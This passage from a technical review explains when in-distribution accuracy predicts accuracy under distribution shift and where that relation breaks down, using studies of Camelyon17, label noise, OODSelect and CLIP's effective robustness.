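### Noise that affects some features more than others

In the Gaussian model, noise grows by the same factor in every direction. If the factor varies by direction, ID accuracy no longer determines OOD accuracy. In another simulation by Miller and colleagues, most features have a variance of 1/2, a few have a variance of 1/200, and the shift adds noise with a variance of 1/8 to all of them. This multiplies the variance of the high-variance features by 1.25 and that of the low-variance features by 26. By the formula for accuracy, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy falls to 87.4% if it uses only the high-variance features and to 59.9% if it uses only the low-variance ones.

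Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding two kinds of random noise to the test images. Isotropic noise, which has the same strength in every direction, gave a poor linear fit, with an R² of 0.44. Noise with the same covariance as the images, and therefore stronger in directions where the images vary more, gave an R² of 0.93. These results confirm a prediction of the model, but both shifts are synthetic, so the test doesn't show how often a change in covariance breaks the line on unmodified images. Many corruptions also give a better linear fit on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and Miller and colleagues leave the reason open.

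### Equal accuracy on the old data, unequal accuracy on the new

Among the natural shifts studied by Miller and colleagues, the line fails most clearly on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images used to test whether models can detect breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. The OOD test images come from a hospital that is absent from the training data and uses different staining and imaging methods. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

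Underspecification means that many different solutions fit the training data equally well, and nothing in training favors the ones that work elsewhere. The Gaussian model rules this out by assuming that the shift direction barely overlaps with any classifier. If hospitals differ mainly in a few properties, such as color, and models rely on those properties to different degrees, the overlaps can be large and unequal.

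Miller and colleagues tried several changes to training to see whether the line would return:

| Training | R², single runs | R², averaged over ten random seeds |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| From scratch, stopped at the best score on ID validation images | – | 0.77 |
| From scratch, stopped at the best score on separate OOD validation images | – | 0.46 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned | 0.05 | 0.14 |
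| With random color changes that imitate differences between hospitals | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Averaging over seeds didn't change the scatter for ordinary training, so luck in individual runs doesn't explain it. Random color changes reduced the scatter most and also raised average OOD accuracy, as we would expect if models differed in their reliance on color. But those models all had fairly high ID accuracy, and the trend might not extend to weaker ones.

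The test set's lack of variety may cause some of the scatter. The dataset's images come from 50 slides, only ten of them from the test hospital, so thousands of test images are closely related. To imitate this, Miller and colleagues built CIFAR test sets of airplanes and cats from altered copies of varying numbers of original images. R² fell from 0.94 with many originals to 0.66 with very few. Repetition in the training set lowered R² much less. It was still 0.89 with only two originals per class.

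A flaw in the ID test can also hide a trend. An early version of the iWildCam benchmark assigned camera-trap images at random to training or ID testing. Cameras shoot in bursts, so many test images were near-copies of training images. Fine-tuned models had similarly high ID scores, but their OOD scores varied widely. The trend was much clearer in a later version, which split the images by date.

The evidence for underspecification in other image tasks is mixed. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) gave ObjectNet as an example, but Miller and colleagues note that accuracy on ObjectNet is still predictable overall. On skin images, only one of D'Amour's four tests was significant (p = 0.03), and that p-value was not corrected for multiple testing.

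### Shifts that leave little to transfer

If a shift removes nearly all the signal, α is close to zero and the line is nearly flat. Every classifier then performs close to chance on the new data, however good it was on the old. Wenzel and colleagues found this pattern when they fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained models on many datasets for *Assaying Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022). *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) sorts those results into four patterns: a rising line, a vertical line, a flat line at low OOD accuracy, and no clear trend.

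When the line is flat, OOD accuracy is predictable, but improving ID accuracy doesn't raise it. Teney and colleagues conclude that models for such tasks need extra, task-specific assumptions built in.

Wenzel and colleagues reported no case in which models that were more accurate on the original data did worse on the new data. Such cases are easy to construct, so their absence needs an explanation.

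### How a trend can reverse

Consider a classifier with two features. A core feature predicts the label equally well in both distributions, while a shortcut, such as the background, predicts it in the original data and points to the wrong class in the new data. Give each feature a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1. If the classifier weights the shortcut r times as heavily as the core feature, its accuracies on the probit scale are

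z_ID = (1 + r)/√(1 + r²) and z_OOD = (1 − r)/√(1 + r²).

| Weight on shortcut, r | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.25 | 88.7% | 76.7% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 50.0% |

Over this range, OOD accuracy falls by 34 points as ID accuracy rises by eight. But a different sample of models from the same setting could produce a rising line. Suppose every model has r = 0.25, and the models differ only in how much weight they put on irrelevant features. The best one gets 88.7% ID and 76.7% OOD, while a poorly trained one, with probit scores half as large, gets 72.8% and 64.2%. The trend rises if the sampled models differ mainly in general quality and falls if they differ mainly in their use of the shortcut.

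Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed reversed trends for this kind of reason. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 from different random seeds and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly every network, longer retraining slightly raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. When they plotted all ten networks together but kept only the models retrained for ten passes, the falling trends disappeared and the points formed the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

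They also trained sets of 24 last layers with a penalty that pushes each layer to respond to different features. These models covered a wider range of accuracies. As ID accuracy increased, OOD accuracy rose to a peak and then fell. A developer who selected the model with the best ID accuracy would have missed the one with the best OOD accuracy.

The result is a valid but narrow counterexample. It concerns one dataset and mostly the last layer of one architecture, and the ordinary models differ very little in ID accuracy. Teney and colleagues also chose the strength of the penalty because it gave a wide range of ID accuracies. Finding the peak in practice would require labeled data from the new hospital.

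### Label noise and irrelevant features

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identify another cause of a reversed trend. They colored handwritten digits so that color correlated with the label, flipped some of the training labels, and trained small networks until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. The OOD test data had correct labels and a weaker link between color and label. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few labels were flipped, but OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose when many were flipped.

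They then trained more than 400 models on a version of the FMoW satellite images in which they had tied the label to the region and added label noise with probability 0.5. The trend reversed among models that fitted all the noisy labels. Models trained without label noise showed a rising trend, and those that stopped before fitting every noisy label showed a weaker one. The link between region and label was therefore not enough to reverse the trend without memorized noise.

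To fit a wrong label, a model has to use features that have nothing to do with the class. Small weights on many such nuisance features do little harm on the original data, but a shift can move many of these features in a direction that hurts. For a linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues prove that the shift turns a correct answer into a mistake with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = n(τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²).

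Here n is the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, τ and M are the smallest and largest weights on them, γ measures how directly the shift opposes those weights, σ is the spread of the shift, and C is the classifier's largest margin. (These γ and σ are unrelated to those in the Gaussian model.) With τ = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 2, the bound is 36% for ten nuisance features and more than 99% for 50. More training data can make this worse, because at a fixed rate of label noise the classifier has more wrong labels to memorize.

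Both image experiments used planted correlations, and the satellite experiment used far more label noise than a carefully checked dataset would contain. The experiments show that the mechanism works on images, but they don't show how often it occurs naturally.

The relation between accuracies can also be curved. Liang and colleagues, cited by Sanyal and colleagues, found a nonlinear "accuracy-on-the-curve" under subpopulation shift, where the groups stay the same but their shares change. This can happen in the two-feature example if one group contains images with a helpful shortcut and another contains images with a misleading one. Then z_ID² + z_OOD² = 2 for every r, so the models lie on an arc of a circle when plotted on the probit scale.

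### Subsets on which better models do worse

A rising line for a whole test set can hide falling lines within it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find the images responsible. Let Z_ij be 1 if model i classifies image j correctly and 0 otherwise, and let s_j be 1 if image j is in the subset. For a subset of S images, model i has the accuracy

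acc_s(i) = (1/S) Σ_j Z_ij s_j.

OODSelect looks for the choice of s that minimizes

corr(Φ⁻¹(acc_ID), Φ⁻¹(acc_s)) + λ(S − Σ_j s_j)²,

where the correlation runs across models and the penalty keeps the subset at the chosen size. Searching through all possible subsets is infeasible, so the method lets each s_j take any value between 0 and 1 and improves the values step by step with gradient descent.

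The team trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. They used 60% of the models to choose the images and 20% to tune the method, and calculated the reported correlations on the remaining 20%. As controls, they drew random subsets of the same size and subsets of the images that models most often got wrong. For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't dominate it.

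| OOD test set | Images or texts | Correlation, full set | Subset size | Correlation, chosen subset | Rank correlation, chosen subset | Correlation, random subset | Correlation, hardest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
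| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 | −0.62 | +0.28 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Camera traps | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 | −0.40 | −0.54 | 0.90 | −0.22 |
| Photographs from LabelMe | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 | −0.33 | −0.43 | 0.94 | −0.23 |
| Sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 | −0.30 | +0.35 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

The most striking result comes from chest X-rays, where models trained on four collections had to classify images from a fifth as normal or abnormal. A plot in the paper gives a correlation between ID and OOD accuracy of 0.86 across all 71,433 images and −0.60 on the 55,000 chosen images. The paper's full table of results, used above, gives 0.85 and −0.46 (standard error 0.14). The signs match, and for 50,000 images the table gives a much stronger negative correlation of −0.83.

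Salaudeen and colleagues report that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions. This is true for the X-rays and the comments, but not for the chosen subsets from hospital 5 and the sketches, where the rank correlation is positive. A few models with extreme scores probably cause the negative correlation there.

The control with the hardest examples only partly rules out difficulty as the explanation. Many of the smaller subsets have a correlation of exactly zero, probably because nearly every model gets every example wrong, which leaves no variation to correlate. At some sizes, the hardest examples also show a negative correlation, such as −0.44 for 7,500 X-rays and −0.51 for 500 images from hospital 5. But difficulty can't explain the negative correlation in large subsets of X-rays. At 50,000 images, the correlation is +0.80 for the hardest examples and −0.83 for the chosen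 ones.

### How much a chosen subset can prove

The obvious objection is that a search for negative correlation will find some. For two models, there is almost always a large subset of the test set on which the weaker one scores higher. If one model is 70% accurate and the other 80%, and only the weaker model is right on 5% of the images (typical for ImageNet models), then only the stronger model is right on 15%. Without those 15%, the weaker model wins on the rest of the test set, by 82.4% to 76.5%. The size of a subset that contains 77% of the X-rays is therefore not surprising.

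The held-out models are much better evidence. The trend also appeared in these models, which weren't used to choose the images, though it should have vanished there if the search had only exploited accidents in the models that were. On X-rays, a weaker trend remained even when the two groups of models came from different architecture families. Networks with higher ID accuracy evidently make some of the same new mistakes. The chosen X-rays also aren't all from one class, since 39% of them show no abnormality, compared with 38% of the full set.

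However, the team held out models but not images. Selecting the images requires correct labels and hundreds of trained models, so nobody can tell in advance whether a new patient's X-ray belongs to the problem group. A more convincing test would describe the group in terms of patients or equipment, then check the trend on new images that fit the description. Salaudeen and colleagues began such a description by comparing the chosen images with the full set. A label for less common conditions of the lung lining applied to 68% of the chosen images and 61% of the full set, and the two sets also differed in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. These differences are statistically significant, but a seven-point difference in one label is too small to show whether a given image belongs to the group.

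A correlation also doesn't show how large the accuracy differences are. It can be close to −1 even if the models with the best ID accuracy score only one point lower on the subset than those with the worst. The cause of the negative correlation is also uncertain. When the team applied pretrained vision-language models zero-shot, accuracy on the chosen X-rays rose with ID accuracy (correlation 0.94). This fits the idea that the other models learned misleading features from the training hospitals, but the team warns against treating it as evidence of robustness, since the vision-language models may have seen the datasets during pretraining.

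OODSelect therefore shows that accuracy on particular images can repeatedly fall as average accuracy improves. The line still holds for the whole test set, and random subsets reproduce it. In the preprint's abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive correlation is "often" an artifact of pooling different examples, but in the conference version they write only that it "can be" one.

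### Why studies of Camelyon17 disagree

Three of these studies used Camelyon17 and found different trends:

| Study | Models | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | Networks and simpler models trained from scratch, with many architectures and seeds | Wide scatter, R² of 0.40 |
| Teney and colleagues | One architecture with a retrained last layer, followed over successive passes | Falling within most networks, vertical when pooled |
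| Salaudeen and colleagues | 944 models with varied architectures, settings and pretraining | Rising, with an R² of 0.98 for hospital 4 and 0.64 for hospital 5 |

The R² values in the last row are the squares of the correlations 0.99 and 0.80. The models differ between the studies as the two-feature example would suggest. Models in a collection that runs from poor to good differ mostly in general quality, which affects both accuracies in the same direction. Following one network through the end of its training removes most of those differences, which exposes a trade-off. Extreme models may also strengthen the rising trend, since the rank correlations are only 0.81 and 0.48.

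The trend on Camelyon17 also depends on which hospital is used for testing. Salaudeen and colleagues excluded hospitals 4 and 5 from training, tested on each separately, and found clearly different correlations. A developer should therefore look at results for models like the ones under consideration, tested on more than one hospital.

### Can a benchmark with a line test for spurious correlations?

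On benchmarks for unfamiliar data, standard training often matches or beats special methods, and models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) concludes that most of these benchmarks don't contain the kind of shift that would expose the harm from spurious correlations, so the results may not mean that the harm is small in practice.

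In the two-feature example, suppose the shortcut keeps half its strength on the new data instead of reversing. A classifier that ignores it still scores 84.1% on both distributions, while one with r = 0.5 scores 91.0% on the old data and 86.8% on the new. The model that relies on the shortcut therefore does better on the benchmark, although it would fail at a site where the shortcut reversed. According to Salaudeen's *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a useful test must reverse the non-causal correlations or weaken them enough. In this example, the shortcut must fall below about 41% of its original strength before a classifier tuned for the best ID accuracy (r = 1) does worse on the new data than one that ignores the shortcut.

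Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when a shift meets their conditions for exposing reliance on spurious features. They also examine leading datasets and find that most still show the line. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen objects to the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use, and says some critical applications need more robustness to spurious correlations.

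One reply is that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds across real data. If a feature helps at every hospital where a model will be used, there is little reason to discourage its use. In the OODSelect paper, Salaudeen and colleagues connect this reply with Wenzel and colleagues, and answer that a feature can help on average and still harm particular groups of patients. This is a good reason to report worst-group accuracy, but it doesn't make the average wrong.

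Whether a benchmark is misspecified also depends on its purpose. A test set from a new hospital measures accuracy at that hospital well, whether or not the line appears. It becomes misleading when someone treats a high score as proof that a model ignores spurious features.

Choosing benchmarks because they lack a line could select some that don't test for spurious correlations. Uneven noise, a test set drawn from ten slides and near-copies in the ID test set can all weaken the trend without any reversed shortcut. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change how features relate to labels. With such data, a researcher can name the correlation that changed and check whether models relied on it.

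## Zero-shot models that score above the line: CLIP and the dispute over why

Before 2021, the models that beat the fitted line on new photographs scored only slightly above it. On ImageNetV2, the best example from Taori and colleagues was about two points above the line. Then OpenAI released CLIP, which classifies images without training on ImageNet's labels and scores far above the line on several natural test sets. Researchers accept these scores but disagree about whether CLIP handles unfamiliar images better or was simply pretrained on more kinds of images.

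### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) learned from 400 million images found on the internet and the text that accompanied them. One network, the image encoder f, turns an image into a vector, and another, the text encoder g, does the same for text. According to OpenAI's announcement of the model, *CLIP*, the model is trained to pick which of 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets belonged to a given image.

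The probability that text t_j belongs to image x_i is

p(t_j | x_i) = exp(cos(f(x_i), g(t_j))/γ) / Σ_k exp(cos(f(x_i), g(t_k))/γ),

where the sum runs over all the texts on offer. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular, and γ is a scaling factor that the model also learns. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the probability of the true pairs.

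To classify a picture, the user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the same formula gives the probability of each class. With γ = 0.01, a class whose cosine is only 0.05 higher than another's is about 150 times as probable. The wording of the texts also affects the result, and OpenAI concedes that finding good wording can take trial and error.

Zero-shot CLIP does not use ImageNet's 1.28 million labeled training images, and the convention of counting ImageNet as its in-distribution test set later became part of the dispute.

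### A comparison at equal ImageNet accuracy

CLIP's developers compared their best model with ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet in the usual way. Both score 76.2% on ImageNet, so the difference in their accuracy on another test set roughly equals CLIP's effective robustness there.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
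| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

The difference between CLIP and ResNet-101 is smallest on ImageNetV2, the set that imitates ImageNet most closely. CLIP still loses 6.1 points there, about half of ResNet-101's loss. On the sketches it loses 16 points, compared with 51 for ResNet-101. The other three sets cover only some of ImageNet's classes, so subtracting their scores from 76.2% would misstate the loss. The 74-point difference on ImageNet-A is the least informative, because that set contains only pictures that a close relative of ResNet-101 had misclassified.

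The zero-shot models closed up to 75% of the gap, averaged over seven natural test sets and with ImageNet accuracy recalculated for the matching classes. Two of the seven are sets of video frames, on which CLIP has an advantage that has little to do with vision. Their classes are broader than ImageNet's, so an ImageNet model has to recognize a "person" through the classes for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver, while CLIP can use the word "person". Giving CLIP each dataset's own class names raised its accuracy by 26.9 points on one video set and 8.3 on the other, but by only 2.3 on ObjectNet.

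OpenAI's explanation was that ordinary models "cheat", like a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past exams. It argued that a model never trained on ImageNet can't learn patterns that hold only there. As evidence, OpenAI reported that fitting a classifier to CLIP's features with ImageNet's labels raised accuracy by almost ten points on ImageNet but did not raise average accuracy on the seven other test sets. CLIP's developers were more cautious about the cause. They said that the variety of the pretraining data or the use of language might matter more than the absence of ImageNet training, and that a zero-shot model can still rely on any spurious correlation that its pretraining data share with the test set.

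### Language, model size and the amount of data

CLIP differs from earlier classifiers in several ways, and in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested which of them explain its robustness. There was already evidence against two explanations, model design and the number of training images. CLIP's developers had varied the size and architecture of their models and found no effect on robustness, so a bigger CLIP model gains accuracy on new data only in step with its accuracy on ImageNet. Earlier work had also shown that training on random subsets of a dataset changes accuracy without changing effective robustness. Unless that pattern fails at a much larger scale, the number of images helps to explain how accurate CLIP is, but not why it lies above the line.

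Language was the most obvious remaining explanation. To test it, Fang and colleagues traced 463,622 of ImageNet's training images back to Flickr and recovered their original titles, descriptions and tags, which included the class name for 94% of the images. They trained a ResNet-50 on the images and text by CLIP's method, and the same image network on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same line on most of the natural test sets, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

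These models were weak, however. The best one trained on the recovered text reached 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, which is too low to leave much room for a difference to show. A second experiment avoids part of this problem. It starts from images on which CLIP does have an advantage and removes most of the language. The images come from YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million captioned Flickr images. Fang and colleagues took a network pretrained on the images alone with SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to match altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class, using a simple word search in place of the text encoder.

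| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then class names found by word search | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two models had similar effective robustness, so an image network evidently does not need to be trained jointly with a text encoder to score above the line.

The wording of the class descriptions didn't explain CLIP's effective robustness either. Fang and colleagues tested more than a hundred wordings, including templates made of random words. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, much as mixing random guesses into a model's answers does. Nor did the contrastive loss, the part of training that pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart, seem to explain it. Three methods that apply this kind of loss, or a close relative, to ImageNet images produced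 little or no effective robustness.

That left the training distribution, which Fang and colleagues call the dominant cause. Language still has an indirect role, because captions let developers train on images that nobody has sorted into classes. Fang and colleagues attribute the benefit to a "more diverse" distribution, but their experiments don't establish this, because they changed where the images came from and did not vary diversity by itself.

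### Six web sources with different strengths

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at the source of the images in *Quality Not Quantity*. They trained CLIP models with the same image network on six collections of image-text pairs and compared the resulting lines on four natural test sets.

| Source | Origin | Pairs, in millions | Sets on which it stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
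| YFCC | Flickr | 15 | None |
| LAION | Web pages collected by Common Crawl | 15 | ImageNet-R |
| Conceptual Captions | Unspecified web pages | 12 | ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps | 350 Reddit forums, mostly photographs | 12 | ObjectNet |
| Shutterstock | Stock images | 15 | ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 5 | None |

No source was the most robust everywhere. On ImageNetV2, all six produced the same line.

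Nguyen and colleagues found that combining two data sources made a model less robust than training on the better source alone, so variety is not enough to make a model robust. A model trained on 7.5 million pairs each from YFCC and LAION fell on a line between those of the two sources, and using all 30 million pairs left it on the same line. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's position to the other's. The extra data still raise accuracy.

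Averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, gives a point on the same line as a single model trained on the mixture. A developer can therefore predict how adding a new source will change robustness without retraining on the combined data.

These models were trained on a few million pairs, but a similar pattern appears at full scale. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) lists scores for two CLIP models with the same architecture, one trained on OpenAI's private dataset and the other on LAION-400M, a public dataset of about the same size.

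| Test set | OpenAI's data | LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| ImageNetV2 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| ObjectNet | 44.1% | 43.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 42.3% | 49.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 69.2% | 73.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 31.4% | 21.6% |

The models are about equally accurate on ImageNet, but the LAION model is seven points better on sketches and ten points worse on ImageNet-A. These differences suggest that each dataset covers some kinds of images better than others. An overall difference in robustness between the datasets can't explain both, because it would favor the same model on both tests.

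### Which test set counts as in-distribution?

Effective robustness compares models at equal ID accuracy. All the comparisons so far used ImageNet as the ID test set, even for models that didn't train on it. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the ranking of models can depend on this choice. They plotted the ImageNetV2 accuracy of 36 models trained on ImageNet and 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC against their ID accuracy. The YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models when the ID test set was ImageNet, but mostly below them when it was held-out YFCC images.

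A model tends to do worse on a test set that doesn't match its training data. If that test set supplies the ID accuracy, the line predicts too little for the model, and its ordinary score on the new data looks impressive. Shi and colleagues therefore predict OOD accuracy from two ID accuracies, x and y, one for each training source:

β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b),

where expit is the inverse of the logit, and regression supplies w_x, w_y and b. Effective robustness becomes

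ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc₁(f), acc₂(f)).

The fitted line is now a plane. For an invented example, let both weights be 0.5 and b be 0. An ImageNet-trained model scores 70% on ImageNet and 40% on web images, and a web-trained model scores 40% and 70%. The plane predicts 55.5% on the new data for both. Suppose both score exactly that, so neither is unusually robust. Suppose also that all ImageNet-trained models have the same difference between their ImageNet and web-image accuracies on the logit scale. One that scores 40% on ImageNet would then score 16% on web images and 26% on the new data. The web-trained model also scores 40% on ImageNet, so it seems to be 29 points above the line if judged by ImageNet accuracy alone. The ImageNet-trained model seems to be just as far above the line when only accuracy on web images is considered.

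To fit planes to real models, Shi and colleagues trained models on ImageNet, on web data and on mixtures of the two. The web data had no class labels, so they made labeled test sets from it by matching captions to ImageNet's class names. The next table gives the average effective robustness of 14 CLIP models trained on LAION, and the fit across all 107 models in the comparison.

| New test set | Effective robustness, ImageNet only | Effective robustness, both ID sets | R², ImageNet only | R², both ID sets |
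|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.5 | −0.7 | 0.216 | 0.982 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.7 | −1.1 | 0.281 | 0.937 |
| ObjectNet | 4.2 | 1.8 | 0.849 | 0.906 |
| Average | 6.0 | 0.0 | – | – |

For models trained on YFCC, the average advantage shrank from 2.6 points to 0.8. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers once both in-distribution accuracies are held fixed.

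A plane has more freedom than a line, so some improvement in fit was inevitable. The second accuracy is also partly a proxy for a model's training data, so the regression could absorb a real difference between the two groups. This is less worrying because the models trained on mixtures lie close to the same plane, and the plane also works fairly well for models that Shi and colleagues downloaded and left out of the fit. These included larger public CLIP models trained on LAION, whose average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points against the line to 1.3 against the plane. On ImageNet-R, though, the plane left 7.5 of their 39.8 points unexplained.

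The method requires knowing each model's training data, so researchers outside OpenAI can't apply it properly to the original CLIP, whose training data are private. It also assumes that the two ID sets resemble each other more than they resemble the new data, which is doubtful if the new data are sketches and the web collection contains many sketches. Accuracy on the web images then partly measures how well a model recognizes sketches, so a result of zero means only that CLIP does as well on sketches as we should expect from its training. An ImageNet model would still lose far more accuracy on them.

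### Removing the closest training images

Web collections contain images much like those in the test sets. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-copies of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's developers found that copies in their own data rarely changed a test score by more than 0.1 points. But a training image that isn't a copy can still help a model if it shows a similar object in a similar style.

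To measure resemblance, Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the cosine similarity s between the vectors that a CLIP model assigns to two images. For a test image t and a training set D, the closeness of the nearest training image is

s(t, D) = max_{x ∈ D} s(t, x).

A LAION-trained CLIP model correctly classified about 35% of the test sketches that had no close match in its training data (a similarity of 0.38) and up to 69% of those that had near-copies. This correlation doesn't show that the near-copies raised accuracy, because unusual sketches may also be harder to recognize. The researchers therefore removed images from the training data and trained CLIP again.

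The experiment started with about 200 million deduplicated LAION images plus ImageNet's training images. For each test sketch, it removed every LAION image that was closer to the sketch than the closest ImageNet image, 8.3 million images in all. The remaining collection was no closer to any test sketch than ImageNet is, so any advantage that depended on closer images should have disappeared.

Deleting these images lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy, 68.3%, would be expected to reach about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so the deleted images accounted for roughly five of the 36 points by which CLIP had exceeded that level. A similar deletion for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. For ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the team had to delete fewer than 300,000 images each, and accuracy on the matching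 test set barely changed.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that high similarity between training and test images can't explain most of CLIP's performance, and that CLIP learns features that generalize better because its training data is large and diverse. But they acknowledged that their experiment left most drawings in the training data. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, they deleted the training images most similar to it, but the model could still train on sketches of cats, chairs and less similar dogs. Their result shows that CLIP doesn't need a close match for each test sketch, but not how well it would do if it had never trained on sketches.

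### Removing whole styles

Some of the same researchers ran that experiment in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They sorted images into natural ones, which keep fine texture, and renditions such as sketches, paintings and graphics, whose textures are flat or simplified. They labeled 19,000 LAION images by hand, with a third category for ambiguous cases, and used most of them to train classifiers that could sort the rest.

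By this count, between 8% and 14% of the deduplicated LAION images were renditions, compared with about 1% or less of ImageNet's training set. The strictest collection from the earlier experiment, which the team had pruned against six test sets, still contained at least 6% renditions, so millions of drawings and paintings had survived the pruning.

The team set the classifier for natural images so that 98% of the images it accepted were natural. This gave them 57 million images, which they called LAION-Natural. They trained CLIP on this set, on a random LAION sample of the same size, and on a version of LAION-Natural in which renditions replaced 13 million of the images. They tested the models on the ImageNet test sets and on DomainNet, a collection that includes photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches. They also cleaned the test sets, because several contained images of the wrong kind.

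| Training data, 57 million images each | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million renditions swapped in | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP trained without renditions lost more than half of its accuracy on them and none on natural images. The random sample used for comparison also contained many ambiguous images that LAION-Natural lacked, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of removing renditions. The swapped version avoids this problem because its only change is to replace natural images with renditions, and it more than doubles accuracy on renditions.

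Some ability did carry over. A model that had seen almost no renditions in training still classified 17.8% of test renditions correctly, and models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. The 17.8% may overstate the transfer, though, because at a precision of 98%, about a million of the 57 million training images could still be non-natural.

All these models were small by the standards of the field, and the best natural accuracy in the table is below 40%. For most rendition sets, the ratio of the natural-only model's accuracy to the random-sample model's stayed near 0.4 as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images, so the experiments give no sign that greater scale improves transfer from photographs to drawings. A much larger model might still transfer more, and these training sets were far smaller than the billions of images used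 to train some later models.

The measurements from the two experiments are compatible, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues present theirs as a direct challenge to the conclusion drawn from the earlier pruning experiment. CLIP can recognize a sketch without having trained on a close match for it, as long as it has trained on plenty of other sketches. Most of its advantage disappears if it has trained on almost none.

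### Lower losses and better generalization

The comparison with ResNet-101 and the LAION experiments strongly support the claim that models with broader training data lose less accuracy on the images that users give them. Someone who needs to classify drawings is better off with CLIP, whether it generalizes to drawings or learned from drawings in its training data.

The other claim is that CLIP generalizes better to kinds of images it has never seen. High scores on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R don't support this, because the kinds of images in those sets were new to ImageNet models but not to CLIP. CLIP does poorly on renditions when they are new to it too. OpenAI reported a simpler example when it released the model. CLIP can read text in many images, but it recognized only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, where people reach 99.75%. OpenAI described this as poor generalization to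 images that the pretraining data didn't cover.

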